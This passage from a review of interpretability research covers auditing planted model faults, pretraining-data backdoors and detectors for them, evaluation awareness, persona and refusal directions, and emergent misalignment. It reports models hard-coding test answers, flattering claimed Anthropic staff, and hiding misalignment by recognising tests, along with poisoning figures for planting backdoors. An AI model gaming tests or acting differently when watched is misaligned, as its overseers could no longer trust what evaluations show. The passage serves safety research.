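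An internal tool could still make a large difference in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAE features related to AI governance, and 14 with an activation oracle. Text completion and prefilling with generated prompts each raised the figure to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped the auditor find this, but user sampling produced messages from people claiming to work there, and the auditor then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

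Evidence from a tool also doesn't help if the auditor misreads it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have followed the clue, so these success rates depend on the auditor as well as the tool.

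The success of text completion is encouraging for work on base models, since they already work by continuing raw text. It worked best on models that had learned from documents, succeeding more than 80 percent of the time. But each of those models had just trained on 40,000 documents about a single behaviour, so its continuations were likely to mention that behaviour. A rare fault would be much less likely to appear in a random sample from a base model trained on trillions of words.

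### Models that explain themselves falsely

Internal tools should matter most when a model gives no explanation for its behaviour, or a false one. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 720 fine-tuned versions of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Each version learned a hidden rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from one to four of ten listed facts. Some versions learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to cite irrelevant facts, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten of a version's decisions, with or without further information, and had to predict its other decisions. The table gives the auditor's accuracy in percent.

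| Information given to the auditor | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Decisions and the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

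When the model explained its behaviour truthfully, asking it for an explanation worked best. Otherwise, the best method was relevance patching, which is related to the gradient methods that find which words in a prompt affect the output. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool measures. Relevance patching gave high scores to facts that affected the decision. Logit lens scores mostly depended on which fact was being scored, whether or not the rule used it. When Zhong and colleagues used the scores to identify the facts in the rule, the gradient methods had an AUROC above 0.79, while SAE features performed at chance.

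Even the gain from relevance patching is modest. A simple program that searched for rules consistent with the ten decisions averaged between 76 and 79 percent without access to the model's internals. However, the program was given the form of the rule, which an auditor of a real model would not have.

### Backdoors from pretraining data

Ordinary testing is especially likely to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. An attacker could plant one by publishing text on the web that developers later collect for pretraining. Earlier research assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack.

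In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant it at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. A reviewer who read a random thousandth of all the documents would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing any of the 250.

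### Detecting a backdoor

The sleeper-agent probes described earlier detect a backdoor as it takes effect, so they could help monitor a model in use. They are less helpful for inspecting a model beforehand, because they have nothing to detect until somebody enters the trigger.

A probe may also miss a trigger that is already active. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a base model with a harmless backdoor from pretraining. When a three-word Latin phrase appears in an English text, the model continues in French. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English. On triggered text, the probes classified the language as English through most of the middle and later layers and switched to French only at the end.

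The signal was still present at every layer. When the researchers corrupted the last token's activation at any layer, the model stopped switching to French. This also harmed its general abilities, so the experiment does not isolate the trigger's signal. However, it shows that an examiner who searches the middle layers for signs of the unwanted output could miss a backdoor.

SAEs can detect a backdoor's trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and found features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger and selected the features by comparing prompts with and without it. Some of these features also did not control the switch in language.

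Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger without knowing the trigger or the unwanted output in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, where the output varies. These are good results, but 13 clean models are a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about a quarter of the time.

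Tools can also help by finding phrases close to a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a version of Llama 2 7B with a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results included "you are now deployed". None of the phrases it found set off the backdoor, but they would give an auditor a good idea of what to try next.

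### Are planted faults a fair test?

Most model organisms get their fault from brief fine-tuning on a single topic, which may leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting the fault matters. They trained 61 small models based on OLMo 2 1B and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often.

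The training method greatly affected how often an AI investigator found the quirk. With an activation oracle, the investigator identified it 41.1 percent of the time on average. When the researchers mixed the quirk into OLMo's normal preference training instead of adding it afterwards, the average was 10.8 percent. For new models trained on the outputs of models with quirks, it was 16.3 percent. Adding unrelated text to the training data had no consistent effect.

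Szablewski and colleagues expect faults from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find, because these would be more entangled with everything else the model learned, but they did not test any faults from pretraining. Their best results came from comparing the altered model with the original. A base model has no clean original, and the nearest substitute would be an earlier checkpoint, which might already contain the fault.

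Planting a fault can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that some of the *Pando* models had lost part of their general conversational ability. They retrained 80 of them with DPO, which repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain its poor results in the original benchmark, although the evidence for this is only a correlation.

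To make such models more realistic, Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend averaging the weights of the altered model with those of the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}$$

Setting q = 0.5, for example, halves every change to the weights. The aim is to find a value of q that keeps the planted behaviour but removes most of the side effects.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

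The most direct way to avoid these problems is to study faults that arose naturally. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds and explains such faults through prompting alone. It samples 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt to find the cause. In 26 of 30 answers to one prompt, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. The code's inputs were named "max" and "min" but did not act as a maximum and minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers.

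The researchers used these cases to test activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and SAEs. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and predicted whether the change would greatly alter the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

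Their explanation is that planted faults stand out, while natural ones often do not. If a model has a secret word, a tool may detect that word in the activations even though it is not in the prompt. In the Gemma example, the cause was already in the prompt, but it was difficult to connect it to the error. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. The NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the changes that altered a behaviour.

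Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also revisited the published cases in which researchers had used NLAs to form hypotheses about why a model misbehaved, including the Russian replies to English prompts. They found that Claude Opus could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour. This weakens the claim that NLAs were needed to form the hypotheses, though a correct guess is easier to recognise once the cause is known.

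The experiment excluded steering and activation patching, because changing the model would have come too close to running the test itself. It also specified which behaviour the predictor had to explain, so it did not measure whether the tools can discover an unknown fault.

An internal method can help when ordinary testing becomes unreliable. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to show no misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it had recognised that they were tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between prompts describing a test and prompts describing a real user, and steered the model away from the test direction. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluations as tests, so the behavioural results could be informative again.

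### Full understanding or practical results?

These results have sharpened a disagreement about what interpretability should aim for. One approach, which Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability, works towards a complete account of a model's mechanisms. It is appealing because researchers who understood everything a model does could rule out hidden deception, not just fail to find it.

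The other approach, pragmatic interpretability, judges a method by whether it helps with a specific problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its move to this approach in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda, who leads the team, says it had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by measures such as reconstruction without learning whether they were useful. The team then tried SAEs on practical tasks and found, as described earlier, that they helped to suggest hypotheses but that simpler methods worked better for known concepts. The team now tries to find an objective test for a new idea after about two weeks, and changes course if the idea fails.

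The pragmatic approach relies on tasks that researchers can score today, but these may be poor substitutes for the problems they care about. A tool that finds secret words might be useless for diagnosing a fault that developed during pretraining. Nanda accepts that researchers must choose their substitute tasks carefully, but argues that without any objective test they can easily fool themselves. Supporters of the ambitious approach face the same difficulty, because they also need some way to tell whether their explanations are right.

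Anthropic, which developed many of the methods for reverse engineering models, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that the company's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only their text may miss more. Another is that AI systems have taken harmful actions against real people and computer systems, and investigators need to find out why.

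Both reasons concern finished models, but Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's alignment, and diagnosis before fine-tuning would serve that aim. To meet the pragmatic standard, a tool for base models would have to help researchers predict something about the fine-tuned model that they could not predict by sampling text from the base model. None of the 2026 auditing benchmarks measures this.

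## Does what is found in a pretrained model survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a direction or circuit found in the base model may not work in the fine-tuned one. In the models tested so far, directions for truth and for several character traits mostly carry over, while those for refusal carry over poorly. Even a direction that carries over may not help much in predicting how the fine-tuned model will behave.

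"Surviving" can therefore mean three things. A direction persists if it points roughly the same way after fine-tuning, or if a probe built on the base model still works. It keeps its causal effect if adding it to the activations, or removing it, still changes what the model writes. The behaviour itself appears only if the fine-tuned model shows it without that intervention. A model could have a direction for malice that steers it well but never write anything malicious in ordinary use.

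Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity close to 0. A similarity of 0.3 therefore indicates a clear resemblance, even though the angle between the directions is about 73 degrees.

### Extracting persona vectors from a base model

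Persona vectors are directions for character traits. The original method of finding them brings out a trait with a system prompt, an instruction that an assistant receives before the conversation starts. Base models have not learned to follow such instructions, so in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) replaced the system prompts with descriptions of a character called Alex. They also turned the original questions into unfinished sentences for the model to continue. For the "evil" trait, they described Alex as intending to cause harm, and one sentence begins "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet".

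They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. For each, they combined 20 unfinished sentences with five pairs of opposite descriptions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well they showed the intended character. The team kept those that scored above 50 on both. The vector v is the average activation on the remaining examples of the trait minus the average on the remaining examples of its opposite.

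To steer a model, they added the vector to its activations h at one layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here μ is the average length of the activations in the model being steered. If that length is 20 and c is 0.5, the added vector has length 10. This scaling matters because activations change greatly in size during pretraining, so a vector of fixed length would have a strong effect at one checkpoint and a weak effect at another. The researchers measured the effect as the rise in the trait score on 20 new sentences that did not describe Alex's character.

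### When the vectors appear

The team repeated this at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. The first usable vectors appeared after roughly 13 billion tokens, about 0.22 percent of pretraining. At 21 billion tokens, the model completed a sentence about Alex's business competitors with a dull remark about making unusual products. With the evil vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them.

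The traits developed at different rates. The evil vector reached its full effect almost at once, while the humorous one still had only a small effect at the end of pretraining. All the vectors may have existed before the experiment could detect them, since the method requires a model that can already write coherent sentences about the trait.

As controls, the researchers steered with random vectors of the same length and with vectors built from the same continuations with their labels shuffled. Neither kind increased the traits much, and the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger. However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, and most of the change came early in training.

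As pretraining went on, before any fine-tuning, the model generally became better at showing a trait when the description called for it, but steering did not strengthen correspondingly. Vectors from checkpoints that seldom produced the trait could steer as well as vectors from later checkpoints.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted evil vectors from the finished base model in two other ways, using dialogues and short stories instead of character descriptions. The three vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each raised the evil score by 10 to 13 points on average across all three kinds of text. They also brought out different forms of the trait. For example, cruelty for its own sake became very rare with the vector from dialogues. So if one such direction found in a base model later weakens, that doesn't show that the trait has gone.

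### Steering the finished model

The researchers next added the base model's vectors to the SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo-3-7B. Even vectors from early in pretraining made the final Instruct model show more of the traits, and vectors from later checkpoints generally had larger effects. DPO weakened the steering effect the most, and the reinforcement learning that followed changed it little. SFT mainly reduced impoliteness, probably because its sample answers are polite.

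The results were less consistent in Apertus-8B, which has different training data and a different tokenizer. The vectors already worked at its earliest public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens (1.4 percent of pretraining). Early vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness also steered the Instruct version. But evil vectors from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it, even though they worked on the base model at the time. The team used a lower steering strength for evil (c = 0.3) than for the other two traits (0.5 and 0.7), which may partly explain the small effect but not why later evil vectors worked better.

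These experiments only added vectors, so they do not show that the same directions cause an assistant to misbehave on its own. Testing that would require removing the directions from a model that already misbehaves. Experiments on refusal show how much removing a direction can change a model's behaviour.

### Truth carries over better than refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two fine-tuned versions, Meta's own Instruct model and an SFT model from the Tülu project. They used the difference of means to find a truth direction in each model, and the directions were very similar. They also tested a probe from the base model on the Instruct model's activations for six sets of statements. Its accuracy was within four percentage points of the Instruct model's own probe on every set, higher on three and lower on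 three.

The base model's truth direction also had nearly the same effect on the Instruct model's answers as the Instruct model's own truth direction. When the researchers used each direction to switch answers between "true" and "false", the effects differed by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. Mistral 7B gave similar results. Researchers have therefore found a truth direction both before and after fine-tuning, as they have with the hallucination signal and the features for unknown names described earlier.

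Refusal was different, because the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the fine-tuned models. Du and colleagues then tried to remove refusals of harmful requests by subtracting a refusal direction, and to cause refusals of harmless requests by adding one. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

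| Model | Refusal direction used | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 21 | 1 |
| Base | Its own | 17 | 59 |
| SFT | None | 99 | 1 |
| SFT | Its own | 79 | 100 |
| SFT | Base model's | 99 | 85 |
| Instruct | None | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct | Its own | 1 | 100 |
| Instruct | Base model's | 95 | 8 |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. Adding it to the SFT model made that model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests, but removing it did not change the model's refusals of harmful ones. The SFT model evidently responded to the direction without relying on it. The same could be true of the persona vectors.

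### Refusal before fine-tuning

The base model in the table already refused about a fifth of harmful requests. Base models can learn to refuse from ordinary text, where people often decline requests, and from some chatbot transcripts in newer training corpora. In a 2024 experiment, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused an average of 48 percent of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. The requests were in a dialogue format, which encourages a base model to write as an assistant.

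In Qwen and Gemma, the chat model's refusal direction could make the base model refuse more often, and removing it almost eliminated the base model's refusals. This suggests that chat training strengthened a mechanism the base model already had. This is consistent with the results from Du and colleagues, who included the same two families but tested transfer from base to chat. A base model may respond to a direction taken from its chat version even if the chat version has come to rely on something the base model's direction does not capture.

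LLaMA 1 is a useful comparison because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. The base model refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, often with a claim that it did not understand or could not help. Removing the refusal direction did not stop these refusals. In Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA 1, removing Vicuna's own refusal direction stopped refusals, but removing the base model's did not. Chat training therefore seems to have added a different mechanism rather than just strengthening the old one. With only one such model, it is hard to know whether this happened because LLaMA 1's pretraining data lacked chatbot text or because LLaMA 1 is less capable than later models.

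A developer who sees refusals in a base model should therefore not assume that safety training will build on them. The same output can come from a different mechanism after fine-tuning, and a tool built to monitor the first mechanism may miss the second.

### Evaluation awareness across training stages

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It can make test results unreliable, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it in six open models and, for Olmo 3 7B and 32B, at four stages of training: the base model, SFT, DPO and the final reasoning model, Think.

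They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair had the same task and style, but one suggested a real user and the other an evaluator. The probe's direction is the average activation at the last token of the real-user prompts minus the average for the evaluator prompts, so a low score means the prompt looks like a test. They tried the probe on 100 messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 100 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty.

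At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, including the base versions of Olmo 3. It rose after SFT and then stayed roughly level. Picking the best of many layers inflates these figures somewhat, and the probe did worse than chance in some Olmo layers, but random directions averaged about 0.5 throughout.

The researchers built a new probe at every stage, so the AUROC shows only that each checkpoint has some direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. Cosine similarity measures how closely these directions align. Between the base model and the later stages, it was 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. Among SFT, DPO and Think, it was at least 0.998, or less than four degrees. Because most of the change happened during SFT, building a probe for the finished model after that stage would lose almost nothing, while building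 it on the base model would mean starting from a noticeably different direction.

The models seldom wrote anything suggesting they thought they were being tested. Heidari and colleagues gave each checkpoint 1,000 MASK prompts, sampled three answers to each, and had GPT-5.4 look for such signs. The table gives the percentage of outputs with at least a weak sign.

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
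|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SFT | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Think | 3.2 | 6.1 |

These rates depend heavily on the instructions to the judge. With looser instructions and a scale from 0 to 100, the same judge model flagged 9 to 15 percent of the base models' answers and 57 to 67 percent of those from later stages as showing signs of awareness. Most of the extra cases were false alarms, such as a model writing that it should stay in character.

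Prompts that the probe scored as more test-like were hardly more likely to produce an answer that mentioned testing. Across the six finished models, the strongest rank correlation at any layer was below 0.19. Even a perfect probe could not have reached 1, because so few answers mentioned testing. If 5 percent did and the probe ranked them all highest, the correlation would be about 0.38. But in four of the six models, the best random direction did better than the probe, so the probe was of little use for predicting what a model would write.

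Steering along the direction made the models mention testing more often. In Olmo 3 7B, the effect grew with each stage of training. In the 32B model, it was strongest in the base model and weaker after SFT, although the researchers' summary describes growth at every stage. Even the strongest effect in the 32B model was smaller than the weakest in the 7B model. The direction for evaluation awareness in Olmo 3 thus partly persists through fine-tuning and has some causal effect on what the models write, but it is almost useless for predicting individual answers.

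### Does the probe detect tests or their format?

Test questions tend to look different from users' messages, so a probe might detect only the format, not anything about being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined this in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova trained one probe on standard benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, so format and purpose always went together. The training data for a second probe also included user messages rewritten as benchmark questions and test items written as casual conversation. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

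| Type of prompt | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned to detect the format. Rewriting messages in a formal, academic tone did not make it misclassify them, so it was detecting structure, such as a list of answer options. The second probe did much better, but this doesn't prove that it had found a general concept of being tested. Its conversational test items were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, which it may have learned to recognise.

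The probe for Olmo 3 is less exposed to this problem because its 16 pairs kept the style constant. But the MASK prompts and WildChat messages used to test it differ in topic, style and length, so some of the AUROC may still come from those differences.

Similar doubts apply when researchers ask models directly. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models judge whether transcripts came from tests. Instruction-tuned models had AUROCs 0.05 to 0.17 higher than base models from the same family, which fits the rise after SFT in Olmo 3. But when the team used prompts like Devbunova's that separated format from purpose, some of the better models fell to chance. For example, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. Some of what instruction tuning adds may therefore be greater sensitivity to how a benchmark looks.

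Nayan and colleagues found that probes still detected the internal signal with an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own judgements below chance. They tested this mainly on small instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, so the result does not show whether the signal in a base model is equally robust.

### What fine-tuning does to circuits

A direction may survive because fine-tuning leaves the underlying computation in place and adds to it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied this in small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. In one experiment, they wrote a program for counting one letter into a model's weights, then fine-tuned the model to count another letter on data where the two counts always differed by the same amount.

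Suppose the original letter is "a", the new one is "b", and every training string has two more b's than a's. The model can get every answer right by counting the a's and adding two. Given a string with five of each, a model that does this would answer seven. Someone who tested it only on strings like the training data would think it had learned to count b's.

Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. Deleting a few neurons or weights often removed it and restored the original ability, as did a little further training on the original task. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple stories. If safety training works this way, that would help explain why further training on harmless data can undo it. This gives developers a reason to take a fault in the base model seriously even when the fine-tuned model no longer shows it.

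*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examined a full-sized base model, Llama-7B, and three models fine-tuned from it. The models had to remember which object was in which box. For example, after reading that the apple was in box F and other objects were in other boxes, a model had to complete "Box F contains the". The team found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that did the task as well as the whole model, then tested the same heads in the fine-tuned models with every other head silenced. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 14.

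| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Llama-7B's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using a LoRA adapter | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, updating all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero, so the circuit clearly survived. But the original heads alone account for only seven of the 16 points that Goat-7B gained over the base model. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of about 175 heads that included most of the original ones. Someone who had only Llama-7B to examine would have found the core of the mechanism but could not have known which heads would be added to it.

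The team also copied activations from the fine-tuned models' circuits into Llama-7B. This raised its accuracy, so the base model could use the improved information. However, when Du and colleagues copied representations of facts between models, those from the base model worked in the fine-tuned model almost every time, but those from the fine-tuned model often failed in the base model. Fine-tuning seems to have kept the old representations while adding new ones that the base model could not use.

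Activations can stay similar after fine-tuning even when something important in them has changed. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine similarity is 0.98, but if the sign of the second number records whether a request is harmful, the activation now indicates the opposite. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared Gemma 3 1B before and after training on reasoning about pairs of sentences. At a late layer, the activations had a similarity of 0.96, but the features that an SAE extracted from them had a similarity of only 0.56. Part of the drop may come from the SAE itself, since a small change in an activation can push a feature across the threshold that switches it on or off.

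Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other three tasks, affected early layers more than late ones, with 30 changed features against 10. But the method lists ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the comparison is between three such directions and one. The starting model, which Chopra calls the "base model", was also the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, so the experiment measures the effects of a second round of fine-tuning, not of turning a base model into an assistant.

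A mechanism can also survive fine-tuning without explaining the change in behaviour. Post-training changes how confident a model is in its predictions, and certain neurons in the last layer are known to regulate this confidence. Du and colleagues found that these neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so something else must have caused the change.

### Measured bias and later behaviour

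In studies from 2021 and 2022, measures of social bias inside pretrained models were poor predictors of the bias the models showed after fine-tuning for a practical task. These measures included how strongly a model associated occupations with one gender. The results are a reason for caution when predicting behaviour from internal measurements.

This is consistent with the evidence, cited by Biderman and colleagues, that bias from pretraining can persist. A model may keep biased associations through fine-tuning while its behaviour depends mostly on the new task and data. A score from the base model alone does not account for that task or data, so a low bias score is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model will treat people fairly.

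## Can the effects of a fine-tuning dataset be predicted?

The same base model can turn out very differently after training on different data, so forecasting methods examine the dataset, usually together with the model that will be trained on it. These methods have had some success at predicting which behaviours will change and whether each will become more or less common, but they are poor at predicting by how much. Researchers have tested most of them on models that were already assistants. A short trial run of the planned fine-tuning is an obvious alternative to all of these methods and often takes little compute.

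### Extractability and evidence

Early work on this question used small models from before the chatbot era. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why fine-tuned models so often rely on shortcuts. An earlier study had fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The fine-tuned model predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90 percent of pairs with that kind of overlap were labelled "entailment". Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90 percent accuracy, so the model had the information but did not use it.

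Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities decide which feature a fine-tuned model uses. The first is how easily each feature can be extracted, which they measured by minimum description length (MDL), the code length that Voita and Titov introduced for probes. If t is the target feature, which always gives the right answer, and s is a spurious feature that usually accompanies it, the relative extractability is

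$$R = \frac{\mathrm{MDL}(s)}{\mathrm{MDL}(t)}$$

A value above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the shortcut. The second quantity is the evidence against the shortcut, which is the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the target:

$$e = \frac{|D_{s\text{-only}}|}{|D|}$$

Lovering and colleagues tested this on 20 small datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one, the model had to learn that a verb must agree with its subject, but every correct sentence also had a singular noun just before the verb, which the model could use as a shortcut. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" fits both rules. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence wrong but keeps the singular noun before the verb, so the changed sentence is a counterexample to the shortcut. They raised e in steps from 0 to 50 percent and recorded the lowest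 value at which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect. The rank correlation between R and this value was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the target was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the models needed, and some models learned the right rule from data with no counterexamples.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona et al., 2023) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively when the target feature was present and negatively when it was absent. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of it. When the target was among the most extractable, the model earned a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature, even after training without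 counterexamples. Three harder tasks needed 1, 5 and 50 percent counterexamples. In the hardest task, which involved counting spaces, a high share of counterexamples seems to have taught the model to write negative text whatever the prompt. The researchers discarded runs that failed to learn a good policy, and they studied only one pair of features at a time.

Both studies require someone to name the two features in advance. Lovering and colleagues also measured extractability by training the whole model to detect each feature rather than fitting a probe to fixed activations, so their prediction method requires a set of small fine-tuning runs.

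They had not shown that extractability causes a model to rely on a feature, but a measurement can predict behaviour without identifying its cause. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data: check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal, or check that the brackets nest properly. In some models, certain attention heads tracked the nesting in familiar strings. These models usually followed the nesting rule on new strings where the two rules disagreed. Switching the heads off, however, showed that some had been making the models less likely to follow that rule. A direction that fails a steering test might therefore still be useful for predicting behaviour.

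### Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning

Lovering's shortcuts were visible in the training data, but since 2025 researchers have found side effects that seem to have little to do with what the data contain. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained assistants to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored", an effect called emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it can also arise in a pretrained model.

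The effect of fine-tuning varies between questions. Zhang and colleagues scored the harmlessness of answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from 0 to 100, before and after training on insecure code. The average score fell from 100 to 78 when the model was asked about its wish, but only to 98 when it was asked for three thoughts. The content of a dataset is also an unreliable guide to whether it will cause misalignment. Training on even the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum caused some broad misalignment, although training on the most downvoted answers caused more. Conversely, a dataset of numbers with sinister associations, designed to cause emergent misalignment, did not do so in the four models that Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained on it.

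In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that never mentions it. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to favour a certain animal, have it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on those numbers. The student then names that animal as its favourite more often, even though nobody reading the numbers could tell which animal it was.

Researchers need control runs to tell whether the teacher's trait or the training itself caused a change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured how far students' internal representations of images moved towards the teacher's trait. The average shift was 5.44 percent for students of teachers with a trait and −0.08 percent for students of a teacher without one. But shifts in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*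 (2026) found that a model's probabilities of naming particular animals rose and fell during training on numbers that carried no preference. Probabilities that were higher at the start fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.87. Researchers should therefore judge a forecast against a model fine-tuned on ordinary data as well as against the starting model.

### Forecasts from reading the data

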